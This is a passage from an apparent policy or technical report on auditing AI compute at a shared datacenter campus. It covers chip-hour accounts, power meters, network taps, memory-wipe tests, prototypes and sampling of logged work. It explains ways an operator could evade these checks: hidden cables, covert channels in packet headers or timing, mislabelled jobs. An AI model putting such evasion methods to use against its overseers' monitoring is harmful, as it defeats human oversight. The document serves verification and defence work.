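| Logged | 31,200,000 | 18,700,000 | 12,000,000 | 61,900,000 |
| Proven idle | 2,300,000 | 1,390,000 | 938,000 | 4,628,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 | 70,000 | 502,000 | 672,000 |
| Unexplained share | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The unexplained 1% could be 2,000 chips running continuously for the two weeks, or 20,000 chips running for about a day and a half. Most of it comes from company C, whose gap equals about 1,500 of its 40,000 chips running throughout. The auditors therefore need a separate account for each company, and preferably for each building, because in a combined total a large company with good records can make a small company's gap look minor.

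A target of 1% would be ambitious. Dean and Larsen argue that, with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error in a company's compute report to about 6% even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. Their figure also covers work the company puts in the wrong category, so the two aren't directly comparable. But 6% of this campus would be about 4 million chip-hours, or 12,000 chips.

Idle time belongs in the account only if the company can prove it. Proving it is easy for a new rack that nobody has connected, or for one that is sealed and switched off, with its power meter at zero. It is harder for spares kept ready to replace failed machines, because they are switched on and draw some power. The auditors could limit how many spares a company keeps running, or ask for more detailed evidence from monitoring devices.

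The account can also balance when the log is false. A company could log a job as using 512 chips when it needed only 256, and do something else with the rest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose crediting the company only with the chip-hours that an efficient version of the job would have needed:

explained chip-hours = operations in the declared work ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

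Experiment R-1041 in the example log has 3,072 chip-hours. At the speed and 40% utilization assumed earlier, each chip performs 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the auditors found that the declared code needed only 5.5 × 10^21 operations, that code would account for about 1,500 chip-hours, and the other half of the entry would count as unexplained.

But honest companies sometimes run inefficient code. Utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. Training programs also often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results, so the chips perform more operations than the model requires. An honest company will seem to have hidden compute if the auditors assume too high an efficiency, but a dishonest one could hide work if they assume too low a figure. Baker and colleagues suggest using an efficiency that companies can reach in practice and giving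 technical help to those that fall short.

### Electricity and heat

Auditors can use the campus's electricity consumption to check the totals without relying on the register. To do this, they need to know roughly how much power each chip accounts for. Epoch AI puts a site with over a million GPUs at more than 1 gigawatt, or about a kilowatt per chip. The eight buildings at Abilene have about 400,000 newer chips and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity, which implies up to 3 kilowatts per chip.

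Suppose the estimate is 2 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of cooling and other equipment. If company A keeps its 100,000 chips in one building, that building should draw about 200 megawatts when all the chips are busy. A reading of 240 megawatts could mean that the building holds 20,000 undeclared chips, or that the estimate per chip is too low. The auditors could find out which by measuring a few racks whose contents they had already checked.

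Even if the meter were accurate to half a percent, or 1 megawatt here, the auditors could not convert megawatts into chips that precisely, because cooling takes more power on hot days, ordinary servers use the same supply, and a chip's consumption depends on its work. If these effects left an uncertainty of 5%, the auditors could miss 5,000 chips, or 1.68 million chip-hours in two weeks, which is two and a half times the unexplained compute of the whole campus in the example. A building meter could therefore reveal an undeclared hall full of chips but would probably miss a few dozen undeclared racks.

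Finer metering reduces the error but needs more equipment. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole datacenter. A meter on the unit that distributes power to each server would show much more clearly which machines were off. Auditors might have to alter the server's design to measure each chip separately.

A meter also doesn't measure power from a cable that bypasses it. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the meter readings with the cooling equipment and the heat that comes out. Nearly all the electricity a datacenter uses turns into heat. Pumps must move about 4.8 tonnes of water per second to carry away 200 megawatts if the water warms by 10°C. Auditors could therefore use their own flow and temperature sensors to estimate power consumption a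 second way, and a company that cheated the electricity meter would have to cheat these sensors too.

High power consumption shows that chips are busy, but it is a poor guide to what work they are doing. Training and inference can both load a chip heavily, and the operator can change the energy used per calculation by changing the number format or clock speed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that even perfect power readings put only a weak limit on how much hidden computing an operator could have done, because different workloads can draw identical power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also expects that classifying work by its power use will be difficult when a state is trying to disguise it, though temporary access to the code might help. On a campus, the building meters are best used to check for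 large numbers of undeclared chips and to confirm that idle machines are off.

### Whose chip-hours are they?

On a shared site, one company may own a chip while another controls it, and the arrangement may change within the two weeks. The register therefore has to record who controlled each chip at each hour. Suppose company C in the table rented 5,000 chips to company A for 100 hours, and A included the work in its log. Once the auditors learn of the contract, they move 500,000 available chip-hours from C's account to A's. C's gap shrinks from 502,000 to 2,000. A's grows from 100,000 to 600,000, because the auditors now compare A's log with the hours available on the rented chips as well as its own. The campus total is still 672,000. Without the contract, the auditors would have spent their time questioning C instead of A.

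If both companies log the rental, A as an experiment and C as a sale to a customer, the campus total is wrong too. The extra 500,000 chip-hours would make the gap appear to be only 172,000. To prevent this, each log entry should identify the chips or racks the job used. The entries that Dean and Larsen propose give the chip type and the hours but no serial numbers, so the auditors would have to ask for the serial numbers. They could then check by computer that no chip appears in two full-time entries at once and that, when several jobs use the same chip, their shares add up to no more than 100%.

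Physically moving chips can also cause double counting. If the auditors count one building on Monday and another on Thursday, a company could show them the same racks twice, perhaps to hide that it had sent other chips to a site the auditors don't know about. The auditors could forbid moves during the count, seal each hall as they finish it, or use attestation to query every chip on the campus within a few minutes. Since each key belongs to a single chip, attestation would keep them from counting the same chip twice.

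Some jobs run on several sites at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than buildings, partly because advances in distributed training will let many datacenters work as one. Suppose company C does half of a 4.8 million chip-hour training run on the campus and half elsewhere, but records the whole run in its campus log. The extra 2.4 million chip-hours, more than three times the gap in the table, could hide unlogged work on the campus. The campus account should include only the hours worked there, under a job number that auditors at the other site also use. If a rule limits the size of training runs, someone must add up the hours from all the sites. O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that could verify which chips have worked together in a cluster, but it still needs research.

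Shared utilities make it harder to work out how much electricity each company uses. One cooling plant may serve all three companies, so the auditors would have to divide its consumption, perhaps in proportion to the heat each building gives off. They would also have to separate the electricity used by AI chips from that used by ordinary servers on the same supply. Scher and colleagues ask countries to avoid housing the two together for this kind of reason, though they admit this isn't strictly necessary and could be inconvenient.

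But a shared supply also gives the auditors an extra check. The power coming through the campus's main connection, plus the output of its own power plants, should equal the sum of the building meter readings, the power used by shared equipment and the known losses. A large difference would suggest that something undeclared was drawing power. If company C secretly ran a cable from company B's building, the campus total would still add up, but B would be paying for the electricity and would have reason to complain.

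When both companies in a rental or transfer are on the campus, the auditors can check both sides of the deal. They can also close the gates and count everyone's chips over a single weekend. At separate datacenters, they would have to coordinate several teams and often rely on one company's account of a deal. But the short distances on a campus also make it easier for companies to cheat together, because they could pass racks or data between their buildings without using the outer gate. The auditors would therefore need seals and cameras on each building's doors, and they would have to trace every power and network cable between the buildings.

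## Monitoring devices on the network and in the machine rooms

The chip count and the electricity meters do not show whether a company's chips were training a model or answering customers. The auditors need evidence of what the chips did, and they can't take it from the activity log because that is what they are checking. Monitoring devices on the network cables, beside the machines or inside the chips could record traces of the work that the company cannot edit.

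### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues sort the possible sources of evidence into six layers. Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a company that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

| Layer | Evidence it could give on a campus | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip runs | Auditors must trust the chip's maker; insecure chips may need replacing |
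| Network taps | Copies or fingerprints of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, to compare with the declared work | Someone must know what signal each kind of work should give |
| Whistleblower programs | Private reports from staff | A cheating company may need only a few loyal accomplices |
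| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted signals, hacking | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work, which need no new technology, could give some assurance with little preparation. They expect that a determined state could get around the chips, taps and sensors until engineers have solved many problems and hired people to try to defeat the resulting devices.

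The layers are also less independent on a campus than they look in a table, because taps and sensors would stand in the same halls and depend on the same guards. A company that corrupted the guards might defeat both at once, though a whistleblower could still report it.

### Taps from the server to the campus gate

A network tap copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. The simplest kind works on optical fibre and contains no electronics. A manufacturer fuses two glass fibres so that part of the light in one passes into the other, which leads to the auditors' equipment. A tap on copper cable has to read the electrical signal, copy it and send it on, which takes fast electronics and adds delay.

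What a tap records depends on where it sits, because a datacenter has several networks. The frontend network connects the machines to the outside world. The storage network connects them to the disks with datasets and saved models. The compute network lets thousands of chips exchange intermediate results and work as one machine. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, compares the options on paper:

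| Where the tap sits | What it records | Main difficulty | Cost, as a share of the datacenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers, job instructions, engineers' logins | Messages hidden in timing and packet headers | About 0.01% or less |
| Storage network | Datasets read, models loaded, checkpoints saved | Splitters may weaken the light too much | 0.3–0.5% |
| Compute network between groups of racks | Numbers that chips exchange in training and in running large models | So much data that auditors could take only random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
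| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges among closely linked chips | Needs help from the makers of switches or signal boosters | No estimate |

A tap captures only traffic that reaches its level of the network or higher. The 72 chips in a GB200 rack exchange data over copper, so a fibre tap between racks would miss that traffic. Some of Google's clusters have more than 9,000 chips, and according to Cankaya, an entire frontier training run could finish inside one of these without crossing a tap placed between clusters. The auditors would then have to rely on the storage network, where the company loads its data and saves the model as it trains, and on the links to the outside. Tapping every server's frontend link would tie each request to a particular machine, but it would take thousands of devices.

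On a shared campus, each company needs network taps around its own buildings, including on any cable to a neighbour. A single tap on the campus's outside link would mix all the companies' traffic and miss anything sent over a cable between two neighbours' buildings. It could still act as a cross-check on the other taps, much like the main electricity meter.

The outside links are cheap to tap because they carry so little. Cankaya starts from a unit of 256 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation that produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Each token usually leaves in its own wrapper of about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out

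385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second

At that rate, a datacenter with 200,000 such chips would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier, about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture, and 300 optical transceivers could handle it. The parts would cost about $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for Colossus 1, a datacenter that xAI built from units of this type. The $885,000 estimate leaves out installation, guards and inspections, which would probably cost much more than the parts. It also assumes that customers mostly receive text. A service that generates video would send out far more data.

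Similar equipment already works where people have reasons to cheat. The German stock exchange in Frankfurt uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because regulators require accurate trading records, according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. But rival states can't agree to trust the device's maker, as an exchange and its regulator can.

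### Accounting for everything that crosses the boundary

A company that ran a secret job would want to get something out of it, such as a trained model, the result of an experiment or a batch of text. The design in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts taps on the outside links. These are meant to make it infeasible to get the results out, though they don't stop the job from running.

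One unmonitored cable would be enough to steal a model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry out in 80 seconds. A record of the traffic would not reveal the theft if the company labeled the terabyte as something harmless. The company therefore has to show that everything it sends out was produced by a declared model from a declared input, and the auditors can check a sample of these claims by repeating the computation.

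A sender can also hide a message in traffic that looks ordinary. The message can go in packet header fields that the sender may choose freely, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers, or in padding bytes that nobody reads. The sender can even encode it in the gaps between packets or in physical properties of the light that carries them. The usual defence is an active warden, a device that intercepts each packet, overwrites the freely chosen fields, and sends it on with new timing. Cankaya and colleagues include one in their proposed Secure Gateway Device, which would sit between the point where the datacenter decrypts incoming traffic and the network that leads to the machines.

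The warden can't fill the free fields with predictable numbers, because hackers could then hijack connections. But whoever chose random numbers for them could use those numbers to send messages. In the proposed solution, the company's device and the auditors' device each pick a number and send the other a commitment to it. They reveal their numbers only after exchanging commitments, and the warden uses a combination of the two. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to choose its number before learning the other's.

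Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second could still leak through a well-protected outside link, and calls this the most important unknown to test. At that rate, the terabyte model would take about 2,500 years to leak. A limit that low would protect very well against the theft or secret training of a large model, but much less well against secret research, whose valuable result may be a few numbers or a paragraph of text. A 1,000-character note is about 8,000 bits and would leak in 80 seconds. If the campus rule limits research, the auditors therefore need other evidence that no secret experiment ran.

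Incoming traffic is harder to control. Customers write their prompts freely, so anyone could hide instructions in them, and the design doesn't try to prevent this. The company must also store all the hashed data for as long as the rules require, which at 600 gigabits per second is about 6.5 petabytes a day. Most of this is repetitive data surrounding the tokens and should compress well, and Cankaya considers storing all the outside traffic feasible.

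### Sensors, and tests of memory

Sensors closer to the machines could support a finer comparison than the building meters. Baker and colleagues describe an analog-sensor layer in which auditors would re-run parts of the declared work on physically secured chips to check that the declaration is accurate. The auditors would then compare the computing that all the declared work should have needed with readings from the power meters and other sensors in the halls.

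The comparison needs a good model of how much power a given job should draw on a given cluster, and Baker and colleagues list building one as an open problem. Because different jobs can draw identical power, the sensors are better at detecting work beyond what the company declared than at identifying the kind of work a hall did. Even for that purpose, the auditors would have to protect the sensors against anyone feeding them false signals.

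Someone might send data past the taps by making a server emit radio waves or sound that a hidden receiver could pick up. The low-trust design therefore has the auditors install radio and acoustic sensors near the servers. To reassure the company, the sensors would send the auditors only an alarm.

A device could also test what a machine has in its memory. The auditors ask for a piece of data that the company says is there, and time the answer. A server reads its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a probe close enough to the server could in principle tell whether the data was there. This test is an optional addition to the low-trust design. According to the design's text, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

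The same test can prove that a machine's memory holds nothing else. The auditors make the company fill the whole memory with random-looking numbers, and they then request a random sample of them. If the machine returns the right numbers quickly, the memory had no room for anything the company wanted to keep. This could erase a partly trained model that the company was secretly training between customer requests. The machine can't do any useful work during the test.

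### Functions built into the chips

Attestation can cover the software as well as the presence of a chip. Secure boot checks each piece of software before the machine starts it. In confidential computing, the chip runs a job in a protected area that even the datacenter's owner cannot read, and signs a statement about the code or model loaded there. An auditor could compare the model's hash in the signed statement with the one in the log.

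Functions built into the chip are closer to the computation than any outside device, and Baker and colleagues think they could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. Some are already common because customers want the security. A signed statement that a chip loaded a certain model doesn't fully account for what the chip did all day. That would require the chip to keep a log of its activity that its other software couldn't interfere with.

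The larger difficulty is trusting the chip's maker. A US auditor at Abilene could reasonably accept a signature from an Nvidia chip, at least alongside other evidence. A Chinese auditor would have to worry about the design as well as the keys, and inspecting the chip wouldn't be enough to rule out sabotage. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing how the silicon is chemically treated, without adding or moving any part of the circuit. The change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope.

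Chip security can also interfere with taps. If the company holds the encryption keys for its traffic, it can supply them after the connections end so that the auditors' equipment can check the recorded data. But confidential computing may keep the keys inside the chips, where even the company can't get them, and the tap would then record data that nobody could decrypt. Auditors who want evidence from both the chips and the taps will have to agree with the company in advance on how these keys will be made available.

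### From captured traffic to a verdict

The low-trust design combines taps, which capture traffic, with later checks. Suppose a customer sends a question to a model running on company A's chips. The question enters a group of machines through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes the contents of successive groups of packets without identifying what they contain. It therefore also covers file transfers, engineers' logins and other customers' requests, so nobody has to decide in advance which traffic will matter.

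In the next step, commitment, the tap sends the hashes through a fibre that splits in two, so that the auditors and the company receive the same ones. The tap doesn't add the time, because it could hide a message in the last digits of a precise timestamp. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The company recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The company also keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes represents, such as an answer to a customer or a file download. The manifest would need to agree with the activity log.

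The auditors then select some of the hashes at random, perhaps weeks later, and send their selection over a one-way link to an isolated room inside company A's own datacenter. The link has only a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end, so nothing can come back along it. The company has to supply the data behind the selected hashes. If it can't, or if the data gives a different hash, it fails the check.

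The evaluation runs on at least three small clusters from different suppliers. The auditors trust one, the company trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each cluster reassembles the data, checks it against the hashes and the manifest, repeats the computation, and checks whether the work was allowed. A result may leave the room only if the clusters agree, and it would normally be little more than a list of the hashes that passed. People have to investigate if a repeated computation gives a different answer or the clusters disagree.

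Separating the steps keeps the equipment on the cables simple, because a tap that only hashes needs no complicated software that a hacker could attack. The difficult judgements happen in the isolated room, on a small sample and without hurry. The auditors can also recheck old records with better software, so a company that disguises a job has to fool future tests as well as present ones.

### Why no chip has to be trusted by both sides

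A monitoring chip transparent enough for both governments to accept would be an alternative, but there is good reason not to make an AI agreement wait for one. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty can trust. According to the low-trust design, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

In the low-trust design, each side trusts only its own electronics and monitors what the other side's electronics send out. The auditors can build the tap themselves. The company doesn't have to trust the tap, because it receives a copy of every hash and can repeat the calculation. A fibre splitter makes the copy, and either side can examine the splitter under a microscope or take it to a laboratory.

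The company might still worry that the timing or colour of the tap's light carries a hidden message. It can put its own relay on the line, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back and forwards the hashes on its own schedule. To let the auditors check that the relay hasn't changed the hashes, another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to their device for comparison.

A similar method works for the fast chips that repeat a computation in the isolated room. These chips are too complicated for anyone to be sure they can be trusted. A simple device that the auditors do trust sends the chips the inputs but not the company's claimed output, then compares that output with the chips' result. Because a sabotaged chip doesn't have the claimed output, it can't copy it to fake a match.

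These arrangements depend on physical security. If the company can run an extra cable through a wall or replace the tap at night, it can send traffic that the cross-checks will not detect. The design therefore requires people or cameras to monitor the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who touches the equipment.

### What the auditors and the company each need to believe

The auditors need to trust that the devices report accurately, and the company needs to trust that they won't leak data or break anything. Measures that satisfy one side often worry the other. For example, a device that recorded every prompt in full would give the auditors excellent evidence, but it would also be the most attractive target on the campus for spies.

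On the auditors' side, the devices don't need to be impossible to defeat. The low-trust design assumes a cheat who wants to stay hidden, and who will therefore be deterred if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

Several moderately good checks can satisfy this condition more cheaply than one perfect check. However, the company could practise by building a replica of the monitoring equipment, trying attacks on it in private, and using only those that work reliably. It would still have to get past every check on the first real attempt, which is a good reason to use devices that don't share parts or suppliers.

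The company worries most about leaks from the isolated room, where machines that the auditors trust process model weights and customers' data, and where a few bits could matter. A malicious machine could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, since the auditors would notice that no result came out. The company and the auditors therefore need to agree on how many such faults they will tolerate. The room could be as small as three server racks, so people could guard it far more strictly than a whole datacenter.

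A more ordinary risk is that monitoring devices will disrupt the links they monitor. Each splitter takes some of the light, and some links have little to spare. If an active tap fails on the only cable to a group of machines, it can take them all offline. In Cankaya's example, a unit that produces 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million would lose $100,000 of revenue for each day of downtime. Companies will probably insist on backup taps and a say in when auditors may touch the equipment.

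Both sides also have to handle false alarms. A hash may fail to match because a company cheated, because a stray particle flipped a bit or because the software has a bug, and the mismatch looks the same in each case. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon end the agreement, but the devices wouldn't deter anyone if the company could explain every mismatch as a malfunction. The low-trust design calls for testing to find out which errors are normal, and for an agreed series of steps that reveal more information until the cause is clear.

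The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with much of this for decades. Its inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, and they leave equipment in buildings that others own and run. One of its traditional seals is a wire loop whose ends meet inside a metal cap. The agency photographs unique marks on the inside of the cap beforehand, and when an inspector removes the seal, technicians compare the marks with the photograph. Anyone who opened the container and fitted a new seal would have to copy those marks. Electronic seals send light through a loop of fibre and record when somebody opens the loop.

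The IAEA's cameras sign their images digitally and sit in housings that reveal any tampering. Inspectors compare the images with the plant's declared movements of material. If a camera fails, they may have to measure the material again, because they can't be sure that none of it moved. AI auditors could adopt the same rule. After a network tap failed, the company would have to prove that the machines were off or accept that their chip-hours count as unexplained.

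At some plants, the IAEA shares measuring instruments with the operator or with another inspectorate, such as the European Union's. Sharing saves money and space, but the IAEA must still be able to draw its own conclusions. To do so, it can take its own copy of the signal close to the sensor, seal the cabinets and cables, and test the instrument against a known sample. Auditors could test a shared network tap in much the same way, by sending known data through it without warning and checking the hashes it produces.

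A broken seal is a clear warning on a container of spent fuel, which may stay closed for months. It would be less telling on the campus in the earlier example, where technicians would replace about 17 chips a week and break seals for good reasons every few days. Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material again after a lapse in monitoring, whereas a finished computation may leave nothing to measure. Seals and cameras would work well for the taps, cable ducts and spare machines, but the busy racks would need people on site.

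### The prototypes so far

Nobody has yet shown the whole chain working on a large cluster, but Amodo Design, a hardware engineering company, has tested some of the parts. Its *Network Traffic Hashing* describes an attempt to hash everything on a 400-gigabit link, a speed common between racks in AI datacenters. The engineers used a server with a 32-core processor to hash artificial traffic sent by a second machine. The server kept up using two fast methods, AES-GMAC and SipHash, when packets had 1,500 bytes or more, but it fell behind at 512 bytes and below. The smallest packets would arrive at up to 595 million per second, more than the second machine could generate.

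The engineers also tried a network processor that could replace a full server on every link. It reached only about 162 gigabits per second because it had to move each packet through its memory twice. They haven't yet tested an FPGA, which Cankaya expects to have more than enough capacity.

AES-GMAC and SipHash use a secret key, and neither is meant to resist someone who has it. In the low-trust design, the company has to recompute the hashes, so it would need the key and might then be able to find different data that gives the same hash. BLAKE3 was the only method tested that works safely without a secret, and it kept up only when the packets had 9,000 bytes. This makes the server's success at 1,500 bytes less useful for a treaty.

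Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* reports tests on a machine with Nvidia H200 chips. Sending enough random numbers to fill a whole rack's memory would take hours, so the machine computes them itself from a short seed. A cheat could then leave the memory free and recompute each number on request. To prevent this, the method makes each number depend on a long chain of others and sets a time limit for answers. The processor could do about 40.9 million hashing steps per second, or 40,900 within a limit of one millisecond. The engineers made each number require at least 65,536 steps, so a machine that hadn't stored it would answer too late.

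In an early calculation, filling 130 gibibytes this way took 61 hours. Dividing the memory into many smaller chains made it much faster. From the measured speeds, Amodo Design estimates that one tray of a GB200 rack would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. The disks are the main obstacle. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged only about 160 megabytes per second over a full wipe, so the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. The engineers may be able to write to several drives at once. Moving the disks out of the trays might help more, but the auditors would then need a separate way to check them. All the memory that machines can reach has to be wiped at the same time, since a company could otherwise move its data ahead of the wipe.

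Amodo Design is also building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. It has not published results. This is the most relevant current project for an activity log, because it would connect evidence from the network taps with a test of what the audited company says it computed.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is working on a different combination inside a government-funded research institute. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first setup of two servers, each with eight H100s, that continue to do real work. The setup is meant to test claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. A small controller starts before the rest of the server, checks the other components and signs the power readings.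 The processors attest to their software and the loaded model. A programmable network card limits and measures the traffic without copying it. Another machine in the cluster compares all these signals with a signed description of the job and issues a receipt.

This setup relies on the chip makers' attestation, so it suits an auditor from the home government better than one from a rival state. Its main contribution may be how it organises testing. The institute's own team will attack the system using a plan that Lucid Computing doesn't see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad. The attacks will include faked attestations, false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering.

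The project is to run for 18 months, and its published figures are targets. One is to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. That is less than two chips' worth of work for 16 chips, but 10,000 chips' worth at a company with 100,000, so the measurement would have to become much more accurate or other devices would have to cover the difference. Lucid Computing says that nobody has solved the step from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices on the cables and making sure that each is properly installed. It also reports that Amodo Design, in its grading of the field, rates the security of the re-running servers, the assurance that taps are correctly installed and physical security as behind schedule.

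## Re-running a sample of the logged work

Taps and sensors give auditors evidence that a company can't edit, but a hash of network traffic doesn't reveal what computation produced the traffic. Auditors can find out most directly by re-running the work. They take the code and data recorded in the log for a job, repeat part of the job on a separate machine, and compare the result with the log. Repeating every job would take a second campus, but a random sample takes far less computing and is enough to make large-scale lying very risky.

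The idea goes back to Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a way to enforce rules on large training runs and takes its title from a DeepMind language model. Under the proposal, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and developers keep enough records of each run to show inspectors how it produced those weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) combined re-running with compute accounting. It concluded that re-running would need a datacenter that every party trusted not to leak secrets, which would be hard to build. The isolated room with three separately trusted clusters is an attempt to avoid needing such a datacenter.

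### One check from start to finish

Suppose the auditors want to check what the company with 20,000 chips did on 12 March. They already hold the hourly commitments to its log. They pick a chip and a time at random, say chip 14,207 at 11:43, and the company opens the log entry for that chip at that time, which is R-1041, the six-hour experiment on 512 chips.

The company now has to supply everything needed to repeat the job around 11:43. That includes the code, the software versions, the data in the order the chips read it, and the seed, which is the starting value for the software's random numbers. The company also supplies two checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, from 11:40 and 11:50. It committed to the hashes of both at the time. In the isolated room, the machines load the first checkpoint, repeat the ten minutes of training and compare their result with the second.

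The machines check an answer to a customer by generating it again from the same prompt, model and settings. Slightly different computations can produce the same text, so *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that the company also record a compressed sample of the model's internal numbers. A cheaper or altered model might give the same short answer, but it would be unlikely to produce the same internal numbers.

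If the result doesn't match, the auditors have to find out whether the company lied about the job or made a mistake, such as recording the wrong software version. The company must also store the original network traffic or use special network software that can regenerate it byte for byte, because the taps hash packets and an ordinary operating system divides the same data into packets differently each time.

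A re-run also tells the auditors how much computing the job needed, which they need for the chip-hour account. Ten minutes on 512 chips is about 85 chip-hours, so a rack of 72 similar chips should take about 71 minutes to repeat the work. If the rack finished in 35 minutes, the auditors would ask what the company's chips had been doing for the other half of the time.

### How many samples are enough

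Let f be the share of the work that the company has misreported. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false entry is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows the results for several values of f:

| Misreported share | Chance of detection, 300 samples | Chance of detection, 3,000 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
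|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | about 30,000 |

As a rule of thumb, auditors need 3 ÷ f samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, where f is the fraction of entries that are false. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 samples are enough whether the log has a million entries or a billion, although 1% of a larger company's work is a larger amount of hidden computing.

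The auditors should sample at random by chip-hour rather than by log entry. If every entry had the same chance of selection, they would almost certainly miss a giant training run disguised as one entry among a million. A random chip-hour from March, however, has about a 32% chance of belonging to the ten-day run that used all 20,000 chips. Dean and Larsen weight their public sample of research projects by compute for much the same reason.

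Small lies are much harder to catch. R-1041 used about 0.02% of the company's chip-hours in March, so if the entry were false, 300 samples would have only a 6% chance of including it. But a company that disguised one such experiment every month would have a roughly even chance of being caught within a year.

*Fides*, an open-source test program inspired by Plan A, demonstrates this on simulated data. A simulated chip hides one training step in each period of work that it declares as inference. The auditor has about a 46% chance of catching a hidden step in any one period and more than a 99.7% chance of catching at least one over ten periods. In the demonstration run, the auditor caught one in the third period. Because the data are simulated, the program tests the sampling and hashing but not whether evidence from real chips would be good enough.

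Three thousand samples would be plenty to check a rule about how a company divides its compute, but rules about individual uses of a model would take far more. If one customer request in a million broke a rule, the auditors would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of finding a violation. The low-trust design is meant to support such rules, including a list of forbidden uses, so it calls for software that screens millions of workloads a day.

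### What the formula takes for granted

The formula holds only if the auditors draw at random from a complete list and can reliably tell a false entry from a true one.

If the company can predict which work the auditors will re-run, it will put its secret work elsewhere. Auditors who never sample weekend jobs, for example, will miss anything run on a Saturday, however many samples they take. The company may also suspect that the auditors' choices aren't random and target its most valuable code. The two sides can address both concerns by selecting samples with a jointly chosen random number, as they would for the active warden. The samples also have to be independent, because ten neighbouring minutes from one job give the auditors little more information than a single minute would.

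Auditors can't sample a job that isn't in the log. If a company left out a training run and logged everything else truthfully, f would be zero, and a million samples would find nothing. The auditors therefore also need the chip count and the taps. They can sample from the tap's hashes as well as from the company's entries, which forces the company to explain traffic it might have preferred not to mention. But if 1% of the campus's chip-hours are unexplained, even a perfect re-run of the logged work won't account for them.

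An unreliable comparison can miss false entries or flag honest ones. If a re-run exposes a false entry only with probability d, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − f × d)^n, where f is the fraction of entries that are false and n is the number sampled. When half of the false entries pass, the auditors need twice as many samples, which is probably feasible. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of honest work fails the comparison, an honest company has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 samples, and it would look just like a company that had misreported 1% of its work. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would reduce that chance to 0.3%.

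### Why two honest runs can give different numbers

False alarms are a concern because the same computation can give slightly different results on different chips. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the answer. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

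An AI chip splits long sums among many small circuits and then combines the partial results. The order of the additions affects how the total is rounded, and it depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Different chips also approximate functions such as exponentials differently. The resulting discrepancies are usually tiny, but a language model writes one token at a time. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny discrepancy can change which one the model picks, and all later tokens are then based on different text.

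*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tests whether these differences are random noise, as many engineers assume. Cankaya ran several families of open models on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. Repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards of the same type, as long as the chip model, software, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. The only true randomness came from certain routines for compressed models, which added partial sums in whatever order they arrived. In the case Cankaya traced, switching to another routine removed the randomness.

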